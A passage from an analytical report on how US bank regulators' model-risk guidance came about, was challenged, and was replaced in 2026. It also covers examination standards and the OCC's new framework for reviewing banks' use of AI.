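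An error of that size is worth a lot of money to a bank. Under the Basel II formula for a standard corporate loan, a bank that estimates a 1% chance of default needs about €74,000 of capital for each €1 million lent. If it estimates 0.5%, it needs about €56,000, which is about a quarter less.

The recession that followed the change might have made any model look too optimistic, but two other results make an honest mistake less likely. The underreporting was greater at banks that gained more from it, and the banks charged higher interest on loans made under the model-based system, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the risk missing from the capital figures. Neither result proves intent. Germany's rules and supervisors also differed from those in the United States.

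Behn and colleagues concluded that simpler, more transparent rules would work better than more complex models. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (2025), they favoured measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's equity with its total assets without using the bank's risk estimates. They also noted that greater distance between banks and their supervisors limits banks' discretion. If they are right, validators were trying to control an incentive that the capital rules had created, and changing those rules might do more good than adding validators.

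### An empty form or too little power

None of these studies directly measures the validators' work. Without them, a bias of one percentage point might have been two. Suppose validators at large banks stop 95 of every 100 dangerous models. The public would hear about the other five only if they lost enough money to cause a scandal. A rejected model leaves at most a confidential memo, and nobody can say what it would have cost. JPMorgan's losses therefore show that the requirement could fail at a well-staffed bank, but not how often it failed.

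One way round this problem is to study a place where oversight lapsed by accident, as John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche did in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). In 1983 the federal supervisor of savings and loan associations, which specialise in mortgages, moved a regional office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas. Most of the supervisory staff quit rather than move, and examinations in the region fell by about a third over two years. Capital rules stayed the same and the associations kept filing their reports. Compared with associations elsewhere, those in the region grew faster, took on riskier property loans and later failed at greater cost.

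This study is the best evidence that on-site examination prevents losses that written rules alone do not. But it concerns government examiners and small lenders in the 1980s that used few models. The region also had an oil and property boom and then a crash, which would have ruined some of these lenders anyway. The study supports keeping examiners in banks much more strongly than it supports any particular validation requirement.

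There are two possible explanations for why validation failed in the cases that became public. One is that it had become a formality, in which reviewers wrote a document, managers filed it, and nobody learned much about the model. JPMorgan's review partly supports this. The group approved a model on limited back-testing, even though it had described the model's process as error-prone. A more careful reviewer would have insisted on more testing. If most validation was like this, removing the requirement in 2026 did little harm.

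More of the evidence fits the other reading, that validation was sound but lacked authority. JPMorgan's reviewers had identified the spreadsheet problem before the model went into use, and one of them later found the errors by looking again. Silicon Valley Bank's old assumption had correctly shown the bank to be over its limit. In Germany, the interest rates suggest that the banks already understood the risk. In each case the information existed, but someone who stood to gain from ignoring it made the final decision, so more testing would not have fixed the problem.

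JPMorgan's directors seem to have reached a similar view. In recommendations the bank published after the losses, they asked for regular reports to the board's risk committee on model risk and model approvals. They also wanted the committee to have a say in hiring or firing the chief risk officer.

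## The dispute over whether banks had to follow the guidance

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote that "all banks should ensure" that their policies were consistent with the new guidance on models. The guidance was not legally binding, but banks mostly behaved as if it were. From 2017, Republican senators and bank trade groups challenged this way of supervising. By 2021 the agencies had bound themselves not to fault a bank just for not following guidance, but their examiners kept using the 2011 text for another five years.

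### How guidance came to work as a requirement

An examiner could not fine a bank for ignoring the guidance, but could issue an MRA (matter requiring attention) about the lapse. In their *Petition for Rulemaking on the Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, which represents leading banks, and the American Bankers Association complained that supervisors had reportedly been issuing MRAs for failure to comply with guidance, and that banks treated MRAs as mandatory. An unresolved MRA is often grounds for lowering the examiners' rating of a bank's management or for restricting the bank's expansion. The Fed generally expected a bank to resolve its substantive supervisory issues before applying to expand. A bank that hoped to buy a competitor therefore had good reason to fix its model validation, even if the guidance was not legally binding.

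Examiners also worked from forms based on the guidance. The October 2025 version of an FDIC worksheet on model risk cites the guidance when describing that risk and gives examiners space to record their findings. The consultancy RSM Canada describes one unnamed bank whose new model-risk specialist had not yet studied the existing programme when FDIC examiners arrived. The examiners issued several MRAs, some marked for immediate attention, and set a tight deadline for fixing the problems.

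There seems to be no public count of MRAs about model risk, so people outside the agencies can't tell how common such cases were. The evidence that banks felt bound by the guidance comes mainly from what they did. KPMG reported in *Model Risk Management* (2020) that most banks based their approach on the 2011 guidance. More than 90% of respondents to the RMA's 2024 survey said they formally reviewed their highest-risk models once a year, as the guidance called for.

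Yearly model reviews take a lot of work at the biggest banks. One of the largest US banks has between 2,500 and 4,999 models, according to Risk.net's *Model Risk* benchmarking study. If a bank had 3,000 models and each review took one person two weeks, the reviews would occupy about 130 people full time.

### The Congressional Review Act

The first legal challenge was to guidance on leveraged lending, which the three bank agencies issued in March 2013. Leveraged lending means large loans to companies whose debts are high relative to their cash flow, often to pay for takeovers. The agencies said that debt above six times a company's annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation would raise concerns in most industries. Senator Pat Toomey asked GAO whether the guidance was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act.

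That 1996 law requires federal agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and GAO before it takes effect. Congress can then use a fast-track procedure to overturn it. The agencies had not sent the leveraged-lending guidance because they did not think it was a rule. They argued that it set no binding standard, was not final, and did not substantially affect anyone's rights or obligations.

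GAO rejected this argument on 19 October 2017, in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*. It agreed that the guidance was only a general statement of policy, which tells the public how an agency plans to use its discretion. But the Act defines a rule to include any general agency statement about the future that is meant to "implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy", and its sponsors had said in 1996 that it covered guidance. A text could therefore be a rule under the Act even if it did not bind banks.

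The decision exposed old guidance to repeal, though it did not change what examiners could do. Congress has 60 legislative days to act after receiving a rule. American Banker's *GAO ruling puts leveraged lending guidance in GOP crosshairs* explained that this period was only then beginning, because the agencies had never submitted the guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2018) adds that Congress treats publication of such a GAO opinion in the *Congressional Record* as a substitute for submission by the agency. Many documents were potentially affected. The law firm Thompson Coburn's *A rule by any other name* (2018) noted that the bank agencies had issued dozens of pieces of guidance in 2017 alone.

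### The 2018 statement and the banks' petition

Eleven months later, on 11 September 2018, the Fed, the OCC, the FDIC and two other financial regulators issued an *Interagency Statement Clarifying the Role of Supervisory Guidance*. They said that guidance lacks the force of law, that they do not take enforcement action based on it, and that examiners "will not criticize" a bank for a "violation" of it. They also said they would limit numerical thresholds in guidance, such as the debt multiple for leveraged loans.

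Under the statement, examiners could still identify weaknesses in risk management that broke no law, and could still cite guidance in writing as an example of sound conduct. If a bank priced mortgages with a model that no independent reviewer had tested, an examiner could no longer write that the bank had violated the 2011 guidance, but could write that relying on the model might cost the bank money and point to the guidance as one way to fix the problem. The bank would probably make the same repair either way. The law firm Davis Polk asked at the time whether the commitment was real progress or an unsteady step.

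In their petition of 5 November 2018, BPI and the ABA pointed out that the statement was itself only guidance, so future officials could ignore it. They also feared that examiners would keep old MRAs open, or replace references to guidance with vague ones to "safety and soundness".

They asked for a regulation that would bind the agencies to the statement. More importantly, they asked for a rule that examiners could issue MRAs and lower ratings only for a breach of a statute, regulation or order, or for a demonstrably unsafe and unsound practice. Under the proposed rule, examiners could raise lesser matters as recommendations that carried no sanction. The OCC and FDIC adopted a similar division in 2026.

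### GAO's decision on the 2011 guidance

On 26 April 2019, Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina asked GAO whether the Fed's letter on model risk was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. On 22 October 2019, GAO answered that it was, in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7*.

The Fed told GAO that such letters do not bind any institution and only make its supervisory views transparent. It gave no opinion on whether this letter was a rule under the Act. GAO found that the letter met the Act's definition of a rule because a federal agency had issued it, it concerned banks' future conduct, and it set out what the Fed expected under its power to supervise them.

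GAO then found that none of the Act's three exceptions applied. The letter was not a rule for particular parties, because it applied to all the banks the Fed supervised, and it did not concern the Fed's own management or staff. The third exception covers agency procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders' rights or obligations. GAO held that the letter did have a substantial effect, because banks use models for central tasks such as approving loans and setting capital, and the letter could lead them to change how they worked. GAO compared the letter with a federal plan that changed which trees loggers could cut in the Tongass National Forest, and with an agency paper that changed how companies calculated royalties on natural gas.

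GAO found that the guidance was non-binding but had a substantial effect on banks, which fairly describes how it had worked since 2011.

By law, the Fed therefore had to submit the letter to Congress and GAO before it could take effect, although banks had already been following it for eight years. ABA Banking Journal (2019) reported that Congress could now overturn it within 60 legislative days. Congress did not, and the guidance stayed in place until the agencies replaced it.

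Later accounts have overstated the decision. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), describes GAO as concluding that the guidance was a rule "carrying full supervisory expectation regardless of its label". GAO did not say this, and it called the guidance non-binding. The decision concerned only the duty to report to Congress, and GAO did not hold that the Fed should have taken public comments before issuing the guidance. Yet Tillis, in a statement quoted in American Banker's *GAO finds Obama-era Fed guidance should have been issued as rules*, praised GAO for making the Fed abide by the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how agencies make regulations. That law exempts general statements of policy from public comment.

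### The 2021 regulations

The agencies granted the petition's first request and refused the second. They proposed a regulation in November 2020 and received about 30 distinct comments. The OCC published its final version on 12 February 2021, the FDIC on 2 March and the Federal Reserve on 8 April, all under the title *Role of Supervisory Guidance*. The regulations made an amended version of the 2018 statement binding on each agency. The petitioners had found it unclear whether the ban on criticising banks for "non-compliance" with guidance covered MRAs, and the regulations specified that it did. ABA Banking Journal (2021) said the agencies had granted much of what the trade groups wanted.

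The Fed would not limit MRAs to violations of law. It said examiners try to catch poor practices before they become violations or unsafe conduct, and that this protects banks as well as the public. It based its authority on its "visitorial powers", the power to inspect and oversee an institution, which the Supreme Court has distinguished from the power to enforce the law. The Fed also would not shield banks from criticism if they followed the examples in guidance, because an example that suits one bank may not suit another.

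| Period or proposal | MRA for departing from guidance | MRA for a weakness that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2018 | Banks reported that examiners issued them | Allowed |
| 2018 statement | Apparently ruled out, but only by a non-binding text | Allowed; the examiner could cite guidance as an example |
| 2021 regulations | Forbidden | Allowed if specific; the examiner could still cite guidance as an example |
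| What the banks requested in 2018 | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the practice was demonstrably unsafe and unsound |

Both sides doubted that examiners and banks could distinguish a criticism based on guidance from one that merely referred to it. One opponent of the regulation told the Fed that the difference would be hard for "human beings to parse in practice", and that examiners might hold back as a result. The American Bankers Association worried instead, in its comment to the FDIC, that a bank that saw guidance quoted beside a formal criticism would conclude that it had to follow the guidance strictly.

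The Fed replied that the distinction was clear. The ABA's prediction seems to have been more accurate at first, since the OCC issued its examiners' manual on model risk six months after its regulation. The guidance had lost some of its formal force, but examiners could still consult it.

### The anti-money-laundering statement

On 9 April 2021, the day after the Fed published its regulation, the three bank agencies issued a joint statement on models that help banks detect money laundering. The 2011 guidance does not mention this use. But Chartis' *Model Risk in Anti-Money Laundering Programs* explains that the guidance defined models so broadly that banks classed many of their tools for fighting financial crime as models.

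For example, a bank's software might raise an alert when a customer makes five cash deposits of just under $10,000 in a week. If criminals switch to deposits of $5,000, the bank will want to lower the threshold quickly. But a bank that treats the software as a model may validate the change first, and the old threshold stays in use until validation is finished. Banks had complained that they could not tell which small changes needed new testing.

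The agencies meant to address such problems, according to a 2021 summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper, *Model Risk Management and Its Implications Under the Bank Secrecy Act*. They did not exempt these systems. Bank Director's *Rightsize Your BSA/AML Model* notes that even if a system was not a model, banks still had to review their thresholds periodically and have someone independent validate the method. But the agencies also reminded banks that the guidance lacked the force of law, which compliance officers could quote when an examiner or internal auditor asked for more. This was an early softening of the 2011 guidance, though the agencies did not change the guidance itself.

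### The banks' case and the replies

The banks' best argument was procedural. Bank Director's *New Rule Settles a Vexing Problem for Bank Exams* points out that agencies issue most guidance without the draft and public comments that normally precede a regulation. If examiners then use confidential examinations to press banks to follow the guidance, outsiders can't see how strictly they apply it. The lawyer Margaret Tahyar told the Senate Banking Committee in April 2019 that officials were making policy choices within "a shadow regulatory system". BPI later argued, in *The Bank Examination Problem, and How to Fix It* (2024), that this secrecy had hidden a failing examination system that was driving good people out of banking.

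Banks also objected to the burden. The RMA found that cost was the main obstacle to hiring enough model-risk staff, and some banks told Risk.net that their models faced excessive reviews. When everything must be reviewed, reviews can become a formality. They can also delay improvements, because a bank may have to keep using an inferior fraud model while a better one waits for approval. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) told the White House's science office that it wanted the government to clarify how the guidance applied, so that banks would adopt AI more widely.

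The 2011 guidance let a bank with a few simple models do less, but small banks also complained about how it was applied. One commenter on the 2021 regulation asked the Fed not to apply large-bank practices to community banks. Another asked that examiners not criticise community banks in written reports for failing to follow "best practices". The OCC accepted part of this complaint in a 2025 notice to community banks.

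Supporters of strong supervision answered that an examiner who has to wait for a violation will often act too late. One told the Fed that delay was especially dangerous at large banks, where an unresolved problem could lead to a wider crisis. Silicon Valley Bank later became a good example. It probably broke no law when it adopted a more convenient deposit assumption in April 2022, but an objection would have been most useful then.

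The Fed also argued that guidance helps banks, which often ask for it, and that a published text makes examiners more consistent than if each relied on personal judgment. It quoted a court's view that Congress had exempted policy statements from public comment for the sake of "effectiveness, efficiency, expedition and reduction in expense".

The banks were divided. When BPI called for repeal of the 2011 guidance, senior model-risk executives at US banks disagreed, according to Risk.net's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say 'no'*. They wanted supervisors and auditors to treat models consistently. These executives had an interest in the outcome, since the guidance justified their budgets and gave them standing in disputes with the business units. But they knew more than the lobbyists about what validation found, and JPMorgan's experience suggests that validators needed that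 standing more than anything else.

The procedural objection is persuasive, but it applies to how the agencies imposed independent validation, not to validation itself. The agencies could have answered it by proposing the main parts of the 2011 guidance as a regulation, with a draft, a comment period and an estimate of costs. The trade groups did not ask for that, and the agencies did not do it. The argument about cost is harder to judge because neither side published figures on how many serious faults validators had caught.

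### Quick to issue and quick to withdraw

Guidance suited the agencies because it was quick and easy to revise. They could extend it to new kinds of bank, explain it in an examiners' manual or soften it for one kind of model, all without a full rulemaking. The regulation on the role of guidance took much longer. The Fed's version took effect on 10 May 2021, two and a half years after the banks' petition of November 2018, even though it mostly restated a short text the agencies had already issued.

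The agencies could withdraw the guidance just as easily. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced both the 2011 guidance and the anti-money-laundering statement through a letter signed by the director of its supervision division. Banks had lobbied over the guidance for years, but the timing seems to have surprised them. A model-risk executive told Risk.net, in *Hopes, fears and 'mass confusion'*, that "nobody knows what to do".

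A footnote in the new guidance cites the 2021 regulations as the basis for its promise of no supervisory criticism. Those regulations had already given banks the same protection under the 2011 guidance for about five years, and they remain in force. A future Fed could bring back the 2011 text by letter, but it would have to amend its regulation before examiners could issue an MRA for non-compliance with that text.

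## The 2026 replacement and what followed

On 6 October 2025 the OCC told community banks, which it defines as banks with up to $30 billion in assets, that they did not have to validate their models every year. Six months later it joined the Federal Reserve and the FDIC in replacing the 2011 guidance for all banks. The OCC and the FDIC then narrowed the grounds on which examiners can demand that banks fix problems. In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI.

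### The notice to community banks

The OCC wrote that some had misread the 2011 guidance's "fixed interval" for full revalidation as a year. As a result, it said, even small and simple banks had run full validations annually or set up in-house modelling teams, whether or not their risks justified the expense.

Besides correcting the misreading, the OCC promised in the notice not to give a bank negative feedback solely for how often or how thoroughly it validated its models, provided the bank had "reasonably determined" both based on its risks and its use of models. An examiner could still argue that a bank's choice was unreasonable, but could no longer object just because a year had passed since the last validation.

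Banks with formal programmes did not usually validate their models every year either. In a 2025 survey by ProSight, 57% of the banks that sort their models into three risk tiers fully validated the riskiest ones every 24 months, and 37% validated the least risky every five years. A small bank that validated every model annually was therefore doing so more often than many banks did for their riskiest models. The OCC called the notice a first step in a review that would cover banks of all sizes.

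### What changed in April 2026

The new guidance is 12 pages long, compared with 21 for the old guidance. The table compares the two texts, as written, on the five features.

| Feature | 2011 guidance | Score | 2026 guidance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | National banks and the banks and holding companies that the Fed supervises | 2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets, plus smaller ones with significant exposure to model risk | 1 |
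| What is tested | All models, in proportion to their importance, with a review at least once a year | 2 | Complex quantitative models, but not generative or agentic AI; no set interval | 1 |
| Who tests | Staff or outsiders who generally have no stake in the result | 1 | Experts with enough independence to stay objective | 1 |
| What a bad result triggers | Repair, restriction or rejection | 2 | Adjustment or redevelopment, which "may be warranted" | 1 |
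| What happens to those who do not comply | No stated penalty; examiners may object | 1 | No criticism for departing from the guidance; action only for breaches of law or unsafe or unsound practices | 0 |

The $30 billion asset threshold excludes most US banks, though the agencies wrote that the guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models or unusual activities. Silicon Valley Bank, which had more than $100 billion in assets, would have been above the threshold.

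The definition of a model is also narrower. In the Federal Reserve's version of the text, a model is now a "complex" quantitative method. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. An anti-money-laundering program that flags five cash deposits of just under $10,000 would probably no longer count, so a bank could change the threshold without validating the change first. JPMorgan's 2012 value-at-risk model would still count because it was a statistical model, even though staff ran it on spreadsheets. A trader's home-made spreadsheet that only adds up positions would not count, although the agencies had earlier warned about such tools.

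Model risk used to mean the potential for "adverse consequences" from wrong or misused models, but the definition now covers only adverse financial consequences. If a faulty credit model turns away good borrowers, the harm to them counts as model risk only if it also costs the bank money.

Banks have more say over how much testing each model gets. A bank can deem a model immaterial based on its purpose and the size of the portfolio that depends on it. The bank then need only list the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. The agencies limit this discretion somewhat by treating models that serve regulatory requirements or manage financial risk as generally riskier. The agencies no longer call for a review at least once a year.

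Validation still "generally occurs" before a bank first uses a model, but the agencies now accept that an "urgent business need" may justify using it sooner. In that case, the bank should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider controls such as limits on its use. The 2011 guidance also allowed exceptions, but they were temporary and came with deadlines for finishing the work, while the new text has no deadline. JPMorgan's trading office could easily have called its need for a new model urgent in January 2012.

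The agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The 2011 guidance also put outcomes above reporting lines, but it generally expected validators to have no stake in the result. The 2026 guidance drops that expectation, so a bank can now more easily argue that a capable reviewer on the developers' own team is independent enough.

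The 2026 replacement weakened the guidance most on what banks should do when a model performs badly. The old guidance told banks to reject a model that was beyond repair and to give risk-control staff the authority to restrict a model's use. The new text mentions adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding a poorly performing model, but does not call for anyone to have the authority to stop its use.

The 2021 regulations already gave banks the protection shown in the final row of the table, so April 2026 was less of a break than the table suggests. The new text repeats that protection on its second page, where bank staff arguing with a validator can find it, so the sentence may matter more inside banks than between banks and examiners.

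The agencies kept much of the method. Sound practice still includes reviewing a model's design, comparing its output with real outcomes, and monitoring it in use. Banks should still validate models they buy from vendors. The agencies also kept effective challenge and its three conditions, including "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". In a footnote, they reserved the power to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk.

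### The new test for unsafe practices

How much that footnote protects depends on what counts as an unsafe or unsound practice, a term Congress never defined. Some courts had relied on a 1966 description, which covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk of loss. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted a narrower definition by regulation, in force since 2 November. The conduct must still be imprudent, but must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, or be likely to harm them or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. In the Federal Register, the agencies rejected "reasonably foreseeable" as the test and declined to attach a percentage to "likely".

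The bar for an MRA (matter requiring attention) is lower, since examiners need only show that material harm could reasonably be expected under foreseeable conditions. Even so, a missing validation may not meet it. Suppose a bank with $5 billion of capital prices a $2 billion loan book with a model that nobody has validated. The model puts the yearly chance of default at 1%, but the true figure is 2%. If the bank loses 40% of the amount owed in each default, it underestimates its expected losses by

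$2 billion × (2% − 1%) × 40% = $8 million a year,

or 0.16% of its capital. An examiner might struggle to call that material even with the true default rate in hand, and without a validation the examiner probably doesn't have it.

The agencies left examiners some discretion. They refused to make examiners quantify the harm, and ask only for "objective facts and sound reasoning". At large and complex banks, the threshold for material harm is lower and examiners can look at a single line of business. The examiner in the example might still succeed, but would have to make an argument about the bank's finances, because pointing to the gap in its controls would not be enough.

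An examiner can avoid that argument if the bank has broken a banking law or regulation, because an MRA for a violation requires no proof of material harm. The agencies say they will use this power only for "substantive" violations, such as repeated ones, and the OCC has proposed to write that limit into a regulation. An examiner can therefore still demand validation directly where a regulation requires it, as capital rules have done for some models at the largest banks, but cannot do so for the many models that only guidance covered.

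The test for imprudence may also weaken over time. Examiners must show that a bank departed from "generally accepted standards of prudent operation", and the agencies agreed with commenters that these standards are not the same as best practice. If most large banks stopped validating a kind of model, another bank that did the same could say it met the accepted standard. The agencies reserved the right to call a widespread practice imprudent, but an examiner would find that much harder than faulting one careless bank.

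When examiners record a supervisory observation instead of an MRA, they cannot ask the bank for a plan to fix the weakness, track whether the bank fixes it, or turn the observation into an MRA merely because the bank has ignored it through several examinations. But they can use the underlying facts when they rate the bank. Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that banks keep tracking observations because unresolved ones could lower their management rating.

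The OCC also changed when its examiners close MRAs. According to Crowell, they must close one as soon as the bank has made the repair and someone has validated it, without waiting to see whether the repair lasts. This is a sensible way to clear a backlog for many weaknesses, but it is riskier for models, because a rebuilt credit model may need a year or more of actual defaults before anyone can tell whether it works. If the fault comes back, examiners must label the finding as a repeat, which makes stronger action more likely.

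The Fed did not join the regulation, but in April it adopted its own narrower MRA test through guidance and brought back non-binding observations. State supervisors had asked the OCC and the FDIC to wait until the Fed was aligned with them, but the two agencies went ahead. Crowell points out that a state examiner may now write a formal finding where a federal examiner would record an observation on the same facts. New York's regulator, which supervises some of the largest US banks, has announced no change to its practice.

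The agencies could withdraw the 2011 guidance by letter, but a future administration would usually have to seek public comment before undoing the limits on OCC and FDIC examiners, because those limits are in a regulation. Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said in a news release that the agency was codifying its approach to help ensure that it "endures" (OCC, 2026).

### The proposed appeals board

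A bank can appeal an examiner's finding within the agency. At the OCC, appeals go to a senior official or to the ombudsman, who reports directly to the Comptroller. Few banks use the process. OCC's *Bank Appeals Process* (2026), a February proposal to create an appeals board, counted 11 appeals to the ombudsman in 2024 among 1,040 supervised institutions. The OCC acknowledged that informal talks might be settling most disputes, but it worried that banks doubted they would get a fair hearing or feared damaging their relationship with their examiners.

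In its guidance on appeals, the OCC also never said whether reviewers should decide a case afresh or defer to the examiner. The Fed's first-stage panels already decide afresh, and the FDIC has described its own process in similar terms. The difference would matter in disputes about models, which depend heavily on judgment. If an examiner calls a deposit assumption poorly supported, a reviewer who asks only whether that view was reasonable may uphold it, even though the same reviewer may have rejected it after weighing the bank's evidence afresh.

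The FDIC published new appeals guidelines in January 2026. The OCC's version was still a proposal when the two agencies published the MRA regulation on 1 September. A fairer appeals process could correct examiners who demand pointless validation work, so it need not weaken supervision. But combined with the narrower MRA test, it would give examiners another reason to record a doubtful case as an observation rather than an MRA.

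### Examiners turn to AI

The April guidance still applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, such as a machine-learning credit score. The agencies left each bank to choose suitable controls for systems that produce text or take actions on their own, and planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. An opinion article in American Banker objected that examiners would still ask banks how they tested and challenged such systems, but banks would have no written guidance on what a good answer looked like.

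That prediction held up. In May the OCC warned that AI was "significantly transforming" the cyber threats banks face. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) took the warning as a sign that guidance was coming. By June examiners were asking banks about AI, and in September state supervisors issued an examination guide. On 4 November the OCC published its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the federal government's new official term for AI.

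The framework has sixteen components, including data, vendors, cybersecurity, testing, and "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge". The OCC's examination materials for AI therefore include independent challenge by name, seven months after the agency withdrew its examiners' manual on model risk. The OCC says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, so it fills some of the gap left in April, but only at the banks the OCC supervises.

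The OCC's framework for reviewing banks' use of AI does not bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not even expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI. The wording is firmest where it restrains examiners. They "should not" treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks "are not required" to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. Almost all the statements about what a bank might do are conditional. Its controls "could" become stricter as the possible consequences grow, and riskier uses "may warrant" more independent validation. The main exception is that AI's contribution to a bank's risks "should be identified, measured, monitored and controlled", but this adds little because the bank is to do so under its existing risk framework.

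Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may also adjust how independent its model-risk work is, based on a system's possible consequences, its rate of change and its reliance on outside vendors. The independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. This is reasonable for a chatbot that drafts internal memos, but less so for an agent that moves customers' money, where the business that profits from the agent may also classify its risk.

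The framework improves on the April guidance in one respect. The OCC tells examiners that a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafting. In April the agencies had excluded simple rule-based software from the definition of a model. Classifying systems by the damage they can do seems better, especially for AI, where a system's complexity is a poor guide to its danger.

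Banks may still treat the framework as a list of questions to prepare for, much as they did with the 2011 guidance. The OCC has restored the question about independent challenge but little of examiners' power to act on the answer. If a bank says that nobody outside the project tested a payments agent, the examiner can record an observation but would have to meet the new MRA standard to require a test.

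### Weighing the changes

The best argument for the new approach is that examiners had too many concerns to pursue the serious ones. Gould complained, in remarks reported by Starling Insights, that examiners wanted to cite "every possible thing on the planet, including the kitchen sink". His example was Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors had seen the danger but failed to make the bank act. The bank had 31 open findings, which supports his point, because managers who have to answer 31 demands at once can easily put off the one about interest rates while they deal with paperwork.

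The agencies also argued that the new MRA test would have covered that case, because throughout 2022 examiners could have considered a steep rise in interest rates reasonably foreseeable and issued an MRA on the bank's vulnerability to it. This is plausible, but it leaves out the bank's change to its deposit assumption in April 2022, after which its own model showed much less vulnerability. An examiner would first have had to discredit the new assumption, and under the 2026 rules could not have done so just by showing that nobody independent had properly reviewed it.

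Opponents of the rule warned, as others had in 2021, that examiners would step in too late. They also warned that banks might improve their short-term results by cutting back on controls. Critics in the Senate objected to the new limits on examiners. In March, *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reported that risk managers feared the government was replacing its own supervisors with banks' internal auditors, which could compromise the auditors' independence.

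The OCC expects the MRA rule to save banks more than $100 million a year, or at least $101,000 on average for each of the 986 institutions it supervises. It also conceded that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure, though it thought this unlikely and did not quantify it. By the FDIC's estimates, the two failures of March 2023 cost the deposit insurance fund roughly $20 billion before it recovered money through a special charge on other banks. That equals about 200 years of savings at $100 million a year. If the narrower standard led to losses that large even once a century, they could outweigh the savings. The comparison is rough, since the savings figure is a minimum, covers every kind of MRA and leaves out banks supervised by the FDIC.

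Practice may also change less than the rules. The American Action Forum, which favours tying supervision to material risk, warned that the shift might remain "largely theoretical" unless the culture among supervisors changed.

Some of the model-risk changes seem easier to justify than others. Freeing small banks from yearly validation looks like a correction, because the 2011 guidance never called for it and the work was out of proportion to their risks. Removing simple rule-based software from the definition of a model is probably also a correction, at least for tools that detect fraud and money laundering, which banks need to update quickly. The $30 billion threshold is harder to judge. Few small banks build complex models, but many buy them, and a fault in one vendor's product could affect hundreds of banks that now have little reason to check it.

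Ending the expectation that someone can stop a bad model looks much more like erosion. It saves banks almost nothing, since they still pay for validation, and the failures at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank suggest that validation lacked authority more than anything else. A bank can still give its validators a veto, but the banks most likely to do so are the ones that needed the guidance least, because their managers already listen to their validators.

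## Why financial rules tighten and loosen: the main explanations

When the bank agencies replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026, they kept effective challenge as a principle but dropped most of what had made it hard for a bank to ignore. They had left that guidance unchanged during the deregulation of 2017 to 2020. Scholars have argued since at least the 1950s about why oversight weakens. Most of their theories predict that officials will eventually cut back a duty like effective challenge, but few predict when they will do so or which part they will cut first.

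### From the Dodd-Frank Act to 2026

Congress passed the 848-page Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, after the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Among other things, the act limited banks' trading for their own profit (the Volcker rule) and required stricter standards, including yearly stress tests, for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets.

In 2012, less than two years after passing the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress exempted many newly listed companies from a costly audit of their internal controls. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, dates the retreat from this exemption. Regulators also drafted elaborate rules on bankers' bonuses under the Act, but by 2018 they had adopted none of them.

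In May 2018 Congress passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, which raised the threshold for stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. The standards immediately stopped applying to banks with less than $100 billion. The Fed could decide which standards to keep for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, and in 2019 it relaxed many of them. Supporters had presented the law as relief for community banks, but it also helped far larger banks. Coffee thinks the old threshold was probably too low and the new one may be too high.

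Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, was below the new threshold when it failed in March 2023. That July, the agencies proposed higher capital requirements for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. Banks campaigned hard against the plan, and in 2024 the Fed's head of supervision offered to halve the increase for the largest banks. The proposal never took effect. The agencies began loosening rules in 2025, under a new administration. They eased a leverage requirement for the largest banks that November and narrowed bank supervision in 2026.

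The 2010 law lasted eight years before Congress made a large cut to it. The 2023 bank failures produced a proposal that officials abandoned in less than two years. By contrast, Coffee notes that Congress left the main financial laws of the 1930s largely intact for about half a century.

### Organised industries and ageing agencies

The best-known explanation is that regulated firms are better organised than the public. Suppose a rule costs ten banks $100 million each and saves 100 million households $20 each. It costs $1 billion and saves $2 billion, so it is worth having. But each bank would spend millions to get rid of it, while few households would take the time to defend a $20 saving.

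Stigler built on this imbalance in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, giving political parties votes and resources in return. One of his tests used US states' limits on truck weight in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where long average rail journeys made trucks less of a threat to railways. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

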